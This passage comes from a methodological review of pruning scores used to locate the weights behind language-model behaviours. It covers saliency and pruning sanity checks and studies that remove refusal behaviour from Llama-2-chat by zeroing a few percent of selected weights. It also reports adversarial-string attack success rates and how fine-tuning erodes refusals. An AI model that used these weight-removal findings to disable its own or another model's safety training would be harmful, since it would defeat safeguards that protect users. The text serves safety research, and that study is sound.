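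Weights can also cancel each other out. If one weight adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting either one alone changes the output by 5, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by extending Optimal Brain Surgeon to choose a whole set of weights for removal at once. Its selection beat other methods when a large share of the network was removed.

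In language models, removing a set of components can do less harm than removing only some of them, because their effects can cancel. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, used the same kind of names task in GPT-2 small and replaced the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on a different prompt. Replacing the 26 heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 4.7, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus a term for every pair, triple and larger group. A set of 1,000 components has 166 million triples, so nobody can measure all the terms, but removing the whole set in one experiment gives their total.

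In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) tested whether ignoring interactions between weights makes SNIP worse at its own task, which is to pick deletions that leave the loss nearly unchanged. When they deleted most of the weights from an untrained image classifier, SNIP rarely kept the loss closer to its original value than the alternatives did, and deleting the smallest weights sometimes worked better. This test is much harsher than removing 1,000 weights from a trained language model, but it shows that a score can be a correct first-order estimate for each weight and still be a poor guide to which set of weights can be deleted with little change in the loss.

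### Scoring a model's reasoning

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) is the fullest test of these problems on a behavior. The behavior is solving grade-school math problems with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Mishra used four models: Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and two DeepSeek-R1 models of the same sizes, which their developers trained to imitate a larger reasoning model.

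Mishra scored each attention head by replacing its output with its average output and measuring how much the loss rose. For neurons, Mishra used attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing an activation. Mishra did not use SNIP or Wanda.

Measuring a rise in loss requires choosing which tokens to compute the loss on. Mishra compared three choices: the final answer with the chain of thought in view, the chain of thought itself, and, as a control, the final answer with the chain of thought removed.

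The first choice, the loss on the official answer, saturates because a chain of thought usually states its conclusion before that answer, so the model only has to copy it. This loss was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 in all four models, which means a probability of at least 99.6%. When Mishra removed the reasoning, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65. Because the loss was so small with the reasoning present, a single head held at least 96% of the total importance in both DeepSeek models, and the order of the other heads was close to arbitrary.

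Mishra then removed the lowest-scoring heads and tested each model on at least 500 new problems. The number removed was the point at which accuracy falls to about half, which was 40 or 44 of the 336 heads in the smaller models and 118 of 784 in the larger ones. The accuracy gap is accuracy after pruning by chain-of-thought scores minus accuracy after pruning by answer scores.

| Model | Repetitions | Cost in accuracy points | 95% interval |
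|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 5 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The choice of tokens clearly mattered in the two small models. The results for the larger models are too noisy to tell whether it mattered there, and Mishra calls the result for the larger DeepSeek model unresolved rather than null.

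It is less clear that saturation caused the damage. Scores based on the final answer without the reasoning were computed from a large loss, yet pruning by them was about as harmful, with drops of 27.6 and 35.9 points in the two small models. A simpler explanation for both failures is that neither set of scores measured the chain of thought, which the model needs to write well to get the problem right. Saturation explains why the answer scores carried almost no information, but these results don't show that an unsaturated answer score would have worked better.

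The study's second finding is that only groups of about 100 neurons or more had an importance that could be measured twice with a similar result. The smaller DeepSeek model has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward parts. Their median effect on the loss was 0.000024, below the smallest measurable effect, which Mishra estimated at 0.0001 using a sham change about the size of a rounding error. Mishra also computed the ranking twice, on separate halves of the data. Agreement between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100, and it stayed above 0.8 for larger groups.

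Mishra also took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the change in loss from removing each whole group with the sum of the changes from removing its neurons one at a time. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, but removing the whole group raised the loss for 45 of them. The sums were also typically about ten times as large in magnitude as the group effects. Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel.

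Another possible explanation is that the single-neuron estimates were biased. Attribution patching uses only the slope, and it failed Mishra's own check against true removal for single neurons, with a rank agreement of 0.65. If a hundred estimates were each slightly too low, they would add up to a large negative sum even if the neurons did not cancel at all. Ignoring curvature could make the estimates too low, because near a minimum of the loss, curvature adds a rise that the slope does not include. Under either explanation, adding up single estimates gave the wrong sign for the group.

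Mishra tried to isolate "reasoning-specific" importance by subtracting each component's importance for comparable text without reasoning. For attention heads, the resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one about as much as it differed from itself when recomputed on other data. For neurons, removing the top 1% by specific importance raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by ordinary importance. The gap was similar at 5% and smaller at 10%, while removing random groups of neurons raised the loss by less than 0.09.

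The result for heads is good evidence that the subtraction picked up mostly noise. The result for neurons is weaker evidence. A set chosen for specificity leaves out components that matter for every ability, so pruning it would damage reasoning less even if the subtraction worked perfectly. A better test would be whether pruning it damages other abilities even less.

Only some of this applies to scores for single weights. The warning about which tokens to score applies to SNIP and the signed score, because both are computed from the gradient of a loss and shrink wherever that loss is near zero. Wanda's formula has no loss, so its scores don't shrink in this way, but they also don't distinguish the tokens that decide an answer from the tokens that copy it.

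The finding on neurons applies only partly to weights. A neuron has thousands of weights, so if removing a typical neuron has no measurable effect, removing one typical weight should have even less. But the studies of refusal and deference take their weights from the very top of the ranking, and the same weights can keep appearing there even if the order in the middle is noise. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, recovered most of their 1,000 weights when they resampled their examples. Mishra also studied only mathematics, in one family of models.

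### Single weights that wreck a model

Some individual weights have very large effects. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, zeroed one weight in the feed-forward part of an early layer of Llama-7B. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, close to guessing. Perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211, so the average loss rose by more than 5 per token. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

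Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight and found between one and six in each model they examined. It multiplies an input that is already unusually large, producing a huge activation that later layers carry unchanged. Removing the weight shrank that activation by 75%. Restoring only the activation recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Removing it also makes filler words more probable. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, but without the weight the most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

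In the newest replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, which made all five models they tested collapse. In five other models they zeroed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in one of these models were bigger than those in a model that had collapsed. They take this to suggest that super weights are not universal. But they did not search the second group of models for unusual activations, which is how Yu and colleagues find super weights, so the experiment mainly shows that choosing weights by magnitude does not find super weights.

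A super weight is also an example of what Shapira and colleagues warn about, curvature concentrated on a single weight. Subramanian and colleagues argue from a one-layer analysis that if a weight's input is M times the average, its gradient is M times the usual size and its second derivative is M² times the usual size. They cite M values of around 1,000. The slope term of the expansion would then be a thousand times larger than for an ordinary weight of the same size, and the curvature term, which a first-order score leaves out, would be a million times larger.

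Super weights and Mishra's result are compatible, since the median neuron can have an effect too small to measure while a few weights have huge effects. But super weights are a poor guide to the weights behind a particular behavior, because everything the model writes depends on them, including refusals. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest activation spikes on each of 1,000 passages of text.

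Larger sets of high-scoring weights can have the same effect. Datta and colleagues ranked the weights of three language models by the signed product and zeroed those at either end of the ranking. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of their tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did far less damage.

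Zeroing weights at either end of the ranking made the models collapse. The first-order estimate accounts for the damage at one end, where removing weights should raise the loss, but not at the other, where removing them should lower it. Datta and colleagues measured accuracy rather than loss, but a model that gets nearly every answer wrong has very probably not become better at predicting the right ones. Most likely, the curvature and interaction terms outweighed the slope term, so removing the weights at the second end raised the loss instead of lowering it.

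## Sanity checks on pruning scores

Researchers can sanity-check a pruning score by destroying the information it is supposed to use and seeing whether the result changes. Suppose a researcher scores a model's weights on a calibration set of refusals, zeroes the top 1,000, and finds that the model refuses far less often. She then recomputes the scores on scrambled text and gets almost the same 1,000 weights. Zeroing them still reduces refusals, but the refusals in the calibration set had almost no influence on which weights the score selected.

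### Saliency maps

The best-known sanity checks come from research on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most for a classifier's answer. People often judged these maps by whether they looked right, but an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a classifier, produces similar-looking maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and recomputed the saliency map at each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new classifier until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained classifier. A map that depends on what the classifier learned should change in both tests. Maps of the plain gradient changed in both, but maps from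 Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers they randomized.

They also tested maps that multiply each pixel by its gradient, much as SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in these maps. The ranking of pixels by the absolute value of this product stayed similar to the original, but the signed ranking lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The unchanged pixel values dominated the product. Similarly, changing the calibration responses for SNIP changes the gradients but not the weights, so two sets of absolute scores could look alike even if their gradients had little in common.

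A method can also fail a sanity check because the test is flawed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network might both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the trained network had to rely on a specific part of the image. In one, they joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient then both gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that passing such a check may be too weak a requirement to show which method is better.

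### Pruning with corrupted data

In 2020 two groups independently applied this idea to pruning. Both studied methods that choose which weights of an untrained network to keep and then train only those. The list of kept positions is called a mask.

*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested SNIP, GraSP and the lottery ticket method. GraSP scores weights by how much removing them would change the size of the gradient, because large gradients should help the pruned network learn. The lottery ticket method trains the whole network, keeps the largest weights and resets them to their initial values. The name comes from the hypothesis that a large untrained network contains a "winning ticket", a small subnetwork that can reach the full network's accuracy when trained alone.

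Su and colleagues pruned networks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained them on the real images. They tested two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet32, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks reached the same accuracy as those pruned with real data. In a second test, they randomly changed which weights were kept within each layer, but not how many. Accuracy again did not fall.

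They then dropped the scores and chose weights at random, using a simple formula that keeps a larger share of weights in early layers than in late ones. The table gives ResNet32's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the full network reached 94.6% and guessing would give 10%.

| Choice of kept weights | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 92.8 | 91.2 | 87.9 |
| GraSP | 92.8 | 91.8 | 89.2 |
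| Random, larger share in early layers | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Random, same share in every layer | 91.8 | 90.1 | 86.5 |
| Random, larger share in late layers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Random selection did about as well as GraSP and slightly better than SNIP, provided that each layer kept a suitable share of its weights. Reversing the shares across layers stopped the network from learning at all. Results varied more on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. With 98% of the weights removed, random selection scored 4.5 points higher than GraSP on ResNet32 but 1.2 points lower on VGG19.

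However, Su and colleagues found the formula by looking at the layer shares that SNIP, GraSP and the lottery ticket method produced. The scores therefore helped them find good shares, even though the study shows that the scores weren't needed to choose weights within a layer.

### Shuffling, redrawing and inverting

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ran a broader set of checks on SNIP, GraSP, magnitude and SynFlow. SynFlow uses no data. It scores a weight by the strength of all the paths through it from input to output, and it prunes in 100 small rounds. They tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

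SNIP beat random pruning across the whole network. On ResNet-18, it could remove 89.3% of the weights before accuracy fell, compared with 20% for random pruning. On VGG-16, the figures were 59% and 20%. These results look like good evidence that SNIP had identified the important connections, which was Lee and colleagues' stated aim for the method.

Frankle and colleagues then changed the pruned networks in three ways before training them.

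| Change | SNIP | Magnitude | SynFlow | GraSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the mask within each layer | No loss | No loss | No loss, sometimes a gain | No loss |
| Draw new initial values for the kept weights | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Keep the lowest-ranked weights instead of the highest | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |

The last row is especially bad for GraSP, which worked equally well when Frankle and colleagues kept the weights it ranked as least useful. Shuffling helps SynFlow because SynFlow tends to remove all of a neuron's weights, and shuffling spreads the deletions out. On ResNet-18, SynFlow eliminated 69% of the neurons at a sparsity where SNIP eliminated 32%. Shuffling reduced SynFlow's figure to 3.5%.

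SNIP passed the inversion check but failed the shuffling check. These results are compatible because inverting a ranking of the whole network also changes how many weights each layer keeps. That change alone could lower accuracy, even if the order of the weights within each layer were uninformative.

### Why accuracy survived

Both groups' results suggest that most of the benefit came from the share of weights kept in each layer. This is clearest for magnitude pruning, which keeps more weights in some layers than in others because the usual initialization gives those layers larger random values. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread of initial values, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

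Shuffling destroyed real structure, since SNIP favors certain connections within a layer, as Pham and colleagues proved for very wide networks. But this structure did not help the networks learn. Before training, the weights in a layer are random numbers from the same distribution, so one usually works as well as another, and training then adapts whichever ones remain.

Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, looked for an explanation in the weights. For each layer, they measured how far the distribution of weights after pruning moved when they shuffled the mask, redrew the initial values, or pruned at random across the network. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the average distance was 0.015 after shuffling or redrawing and 0.048 after random pruning. They do not claim that this fully explains the result. The difference probably again reflects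 the share of weights kept in each layer, because shuffling and random pruning both leave a random sample of a layer's initial weights and differ mainly in the sample's size.

Many ways of dividing the deletions among layers work about equally well. The four methods that Frankle and colleagues tested divided them quite differently, but at the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training did not reduce accuracy, the accuracies of the best and worst methods were within 2.5 points of each other on every network. A bad division can still ruin a network, as the last row of Su and colleagues' results shows.

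### Masks that pass

Later work found masks that do depend on the individual weights. Arora and Teuscher blamed SNIP's failures on its neglect of interactions between weights and proposed Concrete Ticket Search. This method gives each weight a probability of staying in the network, then adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent while holding the weights fixed. Its most successful version is meant to keep the pruned network's outputs close to those of the full network.

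Concrete Ticket Search reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, compared with 67.7% for SNIP. Shuffling Concrete Ticket Search's masks within layers or inverting its ranking lowered accuracy, especially when few weights remained. It kept about the same fraction of weights in each layer as the other methods did, so its advantage seems to come from which weights it kept within each layer.

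SNIP may have done worse in this comparison partly because it pruned the network before any training, while Concrete Ticket Search waited for 3,000 training steps. But Arora and Teuscher also ran a version of Concrete Ticket Search on untrained networks, and it too beat its own shuffled, redrawn and inverted copies. SNIP's failure on these checks is therefore not an inevitable result of pruning early.

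The type of network matters as well. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) studied both ordinary networks and Bayesian versions of them, in which each weight is a probability distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeated this until about 1.2% were left. They scored each weight by its magnitude or, for the Bayesian networks, by the magnitude of its mean divided by its standard deviation.

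In ResNet18 and VGG11, shuffling the mask within layers or redrawing the initial weights reduced accuracy only slightly, while shuffling the mask across the whole network removed the advantage over random pruning. ViT-tiny, a small transformer for images, performed well only with both the original mask and the original initial weights. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this is because the other two networks have built-in structure suited to images, which a transformer has to learn.

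Of these networks, ViT-tiny is the closest to the language models in behavior studies, because it is also a transformer. But it is a very small model trained on 50,000 images, and the experiment did not include SNIP. The error bars come from repeated predictions by the same trained networks, so they do not show how much the results would vary across training runs.

### How far the failures transfer

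All the pruning experiments above used image classifiers, and Arora and Teuscher describe lottery ticket research as still largely confined to image classification. In addition, the failures come from networks that researchers pruned before training, whereas behavior studies score a trained model and don't train it afterward.

Both differences should make the choice of individual weights matter more. The weights in a trained layer are not interchangeable random numbers, and without retraining, the remaining weights cannot adapt to make up for the missing ones. SNIP's failure on an untrained image classifier therefore does not refute the claim that the weights it ranks highest in a language model are important for refusing.

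Frankle and colleagues tested the first difference by repeating the checks on fully trained networks, which they still retrained after pruning. The results of magnitude pruning now depended on which weights it removed. ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy with 73.8% of its weights removed by magnitude, but only up to 49% with a shuffled mask. For SNIP, shuffling clearly lowered accuracy on ResNet-18, lowered it slightly on ResNet-20 and made almost no difference on VGG-16.

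Su and colleagues also found that information from training matters. They fully trained ResNet32, removed 95% of its weights by magnitude and trained the rest further from their learned values. The pruned network reached 93.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 92.0% when they used only half the data to choose which weights to keep, and to 91.3% when they instead shuffled the values of the kept weights within each layer.

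A third difference is the size of the selection. Frankle and colleagues tested whether a score could be used to choose the right several percent, or third, of a network's weights to keep. As with compression, such a test reveals little about the tiny fraction of weights at the top of the ranking, which behavior studies use.

The failures are still a warning for behavior studies. SNIP was derived to score individual connections and clearly beat random pruning, yet choosing connections at random within each layer worked equally well. A behavior study could miss a similar result if it compares its selected weights only with random weights from the whole model. Suppose all the selected weights are in the early feed-forward matrices, and zeroing almost any 1,000 large weights there disrupts the model. Zeroing the selected weights would then do far more damage than zeroing weights scattered across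 the model, even if the score had found only a sensitive part of the network.

### The checks applied to a behavior

Each check can be adapted to test claims about behavior. In the table, the example behavior is refusing harmful requests, and a researcher has already found that zeroing 1,000 selected weights greatly reduces refusals.

| Check | What to zero instead | If refusals fall just as much | If refusals fall much less |
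|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Random weights, with the same number from each matrix | The score found sensitive matrices, but its choice of weights within them added nothing | The choice of weights within each matrix mattered |
| Scrambled responses | The top weights when the score uses altered responses | The effect does not depend on scoring real refusals | The real responses contributed to the selection |
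| Unrelated behavior | The top weights for another kind of response | The score probably finds weights that matter for text in general | The selection has some connection to refusing |
| Inversion | The weights that the signed score ranks as opposing refusals | The sign does not predict the direction of the effect | The sign carries some information, especially if refusals rise |

Shuffling replaces nearly all the selected weights. If all 1,000 were in one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a random set of the same size would share fewer than one of them on average. But all the scores include the weight's magnitude, so the selected weights will usually be larger than random ones, and removing them could do more damage for that reason alone. The random weights should therefore be similar in magnitude to the selected ones.

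A stricter version shuffles the scores within each column of a matrix, where all the weights multiply the same input. If refusals fall just as much, the score has identified important inputs rather than particular weights. This is likely for Wanda in models with a few very large inputs.

It is hard to choose what to scramble in the responses. Shuffling the words makes the text ungrammatical, which could change the top weights for reasons unrelated to refusing. If refusals are instead swapped between harmful requests, even a perfect score should select nearly the same weights, because "I can't help with that" suits almost any of them. Similarly, a trained and an untrained network can both reasonably highlight a digit.

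A better test pairs each refusal, unchanged, with a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe. If the score still selects the same weights, it probably reflects the wording of refusals rather than the link between harmful requests and refusing. A different selection is harder to interpret, because the model assigns a much lower probability to a refusal after a harmless request, and this alone changes the gradients.

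Comparing the two selected sets directly is also useful. If they are nearly identical, what the researcher changed had little effect on which weights the score selected. If they barely overlap but deleting either one reduces refusals equally, then either deleting many different sets can stop the behavior or both deletions damage the model in general. With SNIP, the comparison should use the top of the ranking, since absolute scores across the whole model can stay correlated just because the weights are the same.

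The unrelated behavior should be similar enough to the original to make the check difficult. Recipes differ from refusals in length, vocabulary and tone, so it is easy to select different weights for the two. Apologies for a late delivery are a harder comparison. If pruning the top weights for those apologies reduces refusals just as much, the original set may have more to do with apologizing than with recognizing harm.

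Zeroing the weights with the smallest absolute scores is too easy an inversion test. Most weights have almost no effect individually, so zeroing 1,000 of them would probably change nothing even if the top of the ranking were in random order. A signed score allows a harder test, because it predicts that zeroing the weights at the opposite end of the ranking will make refusals more likely. If the model already refuses 98 of 100 requests, its refusal rate can hardly rise, so the researcher should measure the loss on refusals or use borderline requests. The sets of weights zeroed at the two ends should also include the same number from each matrix, to avoid the ambiguity in the original inversion check.

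Researchers have run some of these checks on language models, at least in part. Datta and colleagues found that zeroing the weights at either end of a signed ranking made models collapse, so the ranking in effect failed an inversion check for general ability. Orgad and colleagues compared their selected weights with random weights and with the next weights in the ranking.

A score could pass all four checks and still give an incomplete list, because the checks compare the selected weights with other weights but don't test for weights that the score missed. For example, a shuffled or inverted selection would be unlikely to reveal dormant backups like those that Gong and colleagues found.

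## Choosing the data and subtracting general ability

To aim a pruning score at one behavior, researchers compute it twice. A calibration set of prompts and responses that show the behavior gives one ranking of the weights, and a preservation set of ordinary tasks gives another. They then take the weights near the top of the behavior ranking and discard any that are also near the top of the ordinary ranking. Wei and colleagues, who established this use, write the result as a set difference:

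S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

Here Sˢ(q) is the top q% of weights in each row by their score on refusals, and Sᵘ(p) is the top p% by their score on ordinary tasks.

Suppose a matrix has a million weights and each list contains 10% of them. If the two rankings were unrelated, the lists would share about 10,000 weights, leaving 90,000 after the subtraction. If the lists shared 60,000 weights, only 40,000 would remain. The size of the selected set therefore depends on the overlap as well as the cut-offs. In Llama-2-7B-chat, lists of equal length that held only a few percent of the weights shared between 37% and 54% of their members, many times the overlap expected by chance.

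Without the subtraction, the method mostly finds weights that matter for everything. When Wei and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda scores on refusals, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% to about 35%. Random guessing would average 37.5%, since three of the tests offer two possible answers and three offer four.

### The responses that define the behavior

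Wei and colleagues gave the 7B model 420 harmful requests from a public benchmark and kept the replies in which it refused. They set aside 100 other requests for testing.

Researchers must choose which tokens of the reply to use when scoring weights. Wei and colleagues compared using whole refusals with using only the opening segment that announces the decision, such as an apology. After subtraction, both versions gave a similar trade-off between lost refusals and lost accuracy. This makes sense if the opening largely decides what follows. However, the two versions may have selected different weights, since removing different sets of weights could do similar damage.

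Results also depend on whether the test includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers often place before the user's message. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) removed 1.3% of the units (whole neurons or channels) of Llama-2-7B-chat. This raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 3% to 19% with a system prompt, and from 18% to 84% without one. Anyone who tested only with the system prompt would conclude that refusal depends only slightly on these units.

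Wei and colleagues included the system prompt in their standard test but left it out of their two adversarial tests, in which an attacker either adds a specially optimized string to the request or manipulates how the model samples its reply. The damaged models did much worse on the adversarial tests, but some of that difference could come from the missing system prompt.

### What the preservation set leaves out

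For ordinary tasks, Wei and colleagues used a public collection of instructions and answers, from which they removed safety-related examples by searching for sensitive phrases. If refusals had stayed in, the weights behind them would rank as important for ordinary tasks, and the subtraction would discard the weights the method is meant to find. But the filter also removes most examples of a model declining or apologizing for any reason, and the subtraction can't discard weights for a skill that the remaining examples don't use.

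The table gives invented examples of weights with different roles.

| What the weight helps with | High on refusals? | High on ordinary tasks? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English grammar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apologizing for anything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing about crime, in any context | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recognizing harmful requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recognizing both harmful requests and trick questions in mathematics | Yes | Yes | No |

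The selected set includes the second and third weights, though neither is specific to refusing harmful requests, and omits the last weight, which refusing may depend on heavily. The set difference contains weights that score high on refusals and lower on one particular collection of ordinary tasks, so it can include weights for other skills and omit weights that refusing depends on.

Adding apologies to the preservation set would help with the second weight. But the ordinary list has a fixed length, so any weights for apologizing that enter it would displace others, perhaps including some that matter for coding. Making a separate list for each ordinary task and protecting every weight on any of them would avoid this, but the protected set would grow with each task, leaving fewer weights to select.

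Set difference also ignores the size of the gap between a weight's two ranks. With both cut-offs at 10%, it selects a weight that scores above 90.1% of the others on refusals and 89.9% on ordinary tasks. It excludes a weight that scores above 99.99% on refusals and 90.1% on ordinary tasks, although the gap between that weight's ranks is about 50 times as large.

Li and Kim instead subtract one score from the other for each unit and rank the units by the difference. This keeps the size of the gap but requires the two scores to be on comparable scales. If one dataset produces larger scores, the difference mostly reflects that dataset. The difference also contains the noise from both measurements. Mishra tried to isolate reasoning this way, and for attention heads the result was little but noise.

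### Cut-offs and the size of the selected set

The scores don't determine where either list should end. Wei and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs over a wide range, removed the weights each pair selected, and reported the pairs that best combined a drop in refusals with preserved accuracy. They used only SNIP for the set difference, because it had done slightly better than Wanda in early experiments.

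They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The intact 7B model had an attack success rate of zero on standard prompts and an average accuracy of 58%. The table shows six of their ten results for this model after removing weights.

| Weights removed | Attack success, standard prompts | Attack success, added strings | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
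| 0.46% | 6% | 94% | 55% |
| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 58% |
| 0.94% | 21% | 97% | 55% |
| 2.03% | 81% | 97% | 51% |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 51% |
| 2.99% | 87% | 98% | 52% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that about 3% of the model's weights are critical for safety, and that removing them destroys its safety while keeping its usefulness. The 3% figure depends on the test. On standard prompts, refusals collapse when somewhere between 1% and 2% of weights are removed, but with the added strings, removing less than 0.5% is enough. The figure also matches the cap that Wei and colleagues set on the share of weights removed when they compared methods.

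The required accuracy also affects the size. The researchers treated an average above 50% as reasonable. Of the ten results, only one kept accuracy at the original 58%, and that model still refused 94% of standard requests. When most refusals disappeared, accuracy was 51% to 53%. Guessing would give 37.5%, so the model had lost roughly a quarter to a third of its advantage over guessing. Llama-2-13B-chat showed a similar trade-off. Its accuracy was 60% when attack success on standard prompts stayed at 30% or below, but removing 2.15% of its weights raised attack success to 98% and lowered accuracy to 53%.

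Choosing cut-offs by their results also inflates those results slightly. With 100 test requests, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the best of many pairs of cut-offs could look several points better than it is. This bias is too small to explain a rise from zero to 92%. Removing these weights therefore has a real effect, but the number of weights depends partly on the search. A different accuracy requirement, attack or ceiling would have given a different number, and the search doesn't rule out a smaller set, chosen by another method, that would have the same effect.

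The phrase test wrongly counts nonsense replies as successful attacks, because they contain no refusal phrases. The models in the table are unlikely to have written only nonsense, since they scored well above guessing on tests of ordinary accuracy. But most of those tests are multiple choice, and a model may still do fairly well on them when its longer replies have become worse.

Wei and colleagues also compared their method with probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations. They trained one classifier for each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. About half the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and even the worst reached 78%. But for the same loss of refusals, removing the heads with the best classifiers reduced ordinary accuracy more than removing the weights chosen by set difference. A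 head can carry information about harm that the model doesn't use for refusing. The comparison is also uneven because set difference selects individual weights, while each head in this model contains about two million. Removing even a well-chosen head therefore takes out many weights that have nothing to do with refusing.

In another experiment, they removed the weights with the lowest scores on refusals. The 7B model became slightly harder to attack by manipulating how it samples its replies, and they inferred that these weights may undermine safety. The absolute scores don't support that inference, because a score near zero predicts that removing the weight will have little effect in either direction. In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made the same attack more effective.

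### Freezing the weights instead of removing them

Further training often weakens a model's refusals, even when the training data are harmless. If refusing depended only on a small set of weights, freezing those weights during training might preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores in the 7B model and training the rest on small amounts of ordinary instruction data.

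With the largest of three amounts of data, attack success was 94% with nothing frozen, 94% with nearly half the weights frozen, and 89% with two-thirds frozen. Freezing clearly helped only with the smallest amount of data, where attack success fell from 53% to 34% with nearly half the weights frozen and to 23% with two-thirds frozen. These frozen sets were many times larger than the 3% in the main result.

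Removal and freezing test different claims. Suppose a model has weights a = 3 and b = 1 and refuses whenever a − b is positive. Setting a to zero gives −1 and ends the refusals, so refusing depends on a. But freezing a at 3 doesn't protect the refusals, because training can raise b to 4. Removing a set of weights only tests what happens when those weights change and the others stay the same, so it can't show whether a behavior will survive when the others change.

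Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. But training also changes the inputs that the frozen weights receive from earlier layers, so the old mechanism could stop working without any new route. Their experiment is consistent with this simpler explanation too.

Li and Kim had more success with freezing, although they froze more than the units they considered exclusive to safety. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions raised attack success from 0.2% to 11.9%, but only to 3.7% when they froze the safety units and the top 6% of units that served both safety and general ability. Freezing helped less in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where attack success reached 61% without freezing, 51% with the same kind of selection frozen, and 41% with all the shared units frozen as well. In this model, however, they applied the method only to the first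 12 layers.

These results don't directly contradict those of Wei and colleagues. Li and Kim's unprotected Llama-2 model lost far fewer refusals than Wei and colleagues' did, so freezing had less damage to prevent. Li and Kim also found that methods that train a small number of added parameters weakened refusals more than ordinary training did, and took this as evidence that their choice of units mattered. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen units would test this more directly.

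### Directions in place of single weights

Safety training changes many weights at once, and the overall pattern of change might be specific to safety even if no individual weight is. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*.

They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version. They then applied singular value decomposition to each matrix of changes, which breaks it into directions and orders them by how much of the total change each accounts for. The leading directions form a candidate "safety subspace". Next they trained the safe model further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along the leading directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should account for much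 of the change from training on harmful answers and little of the change from training on mathematics.

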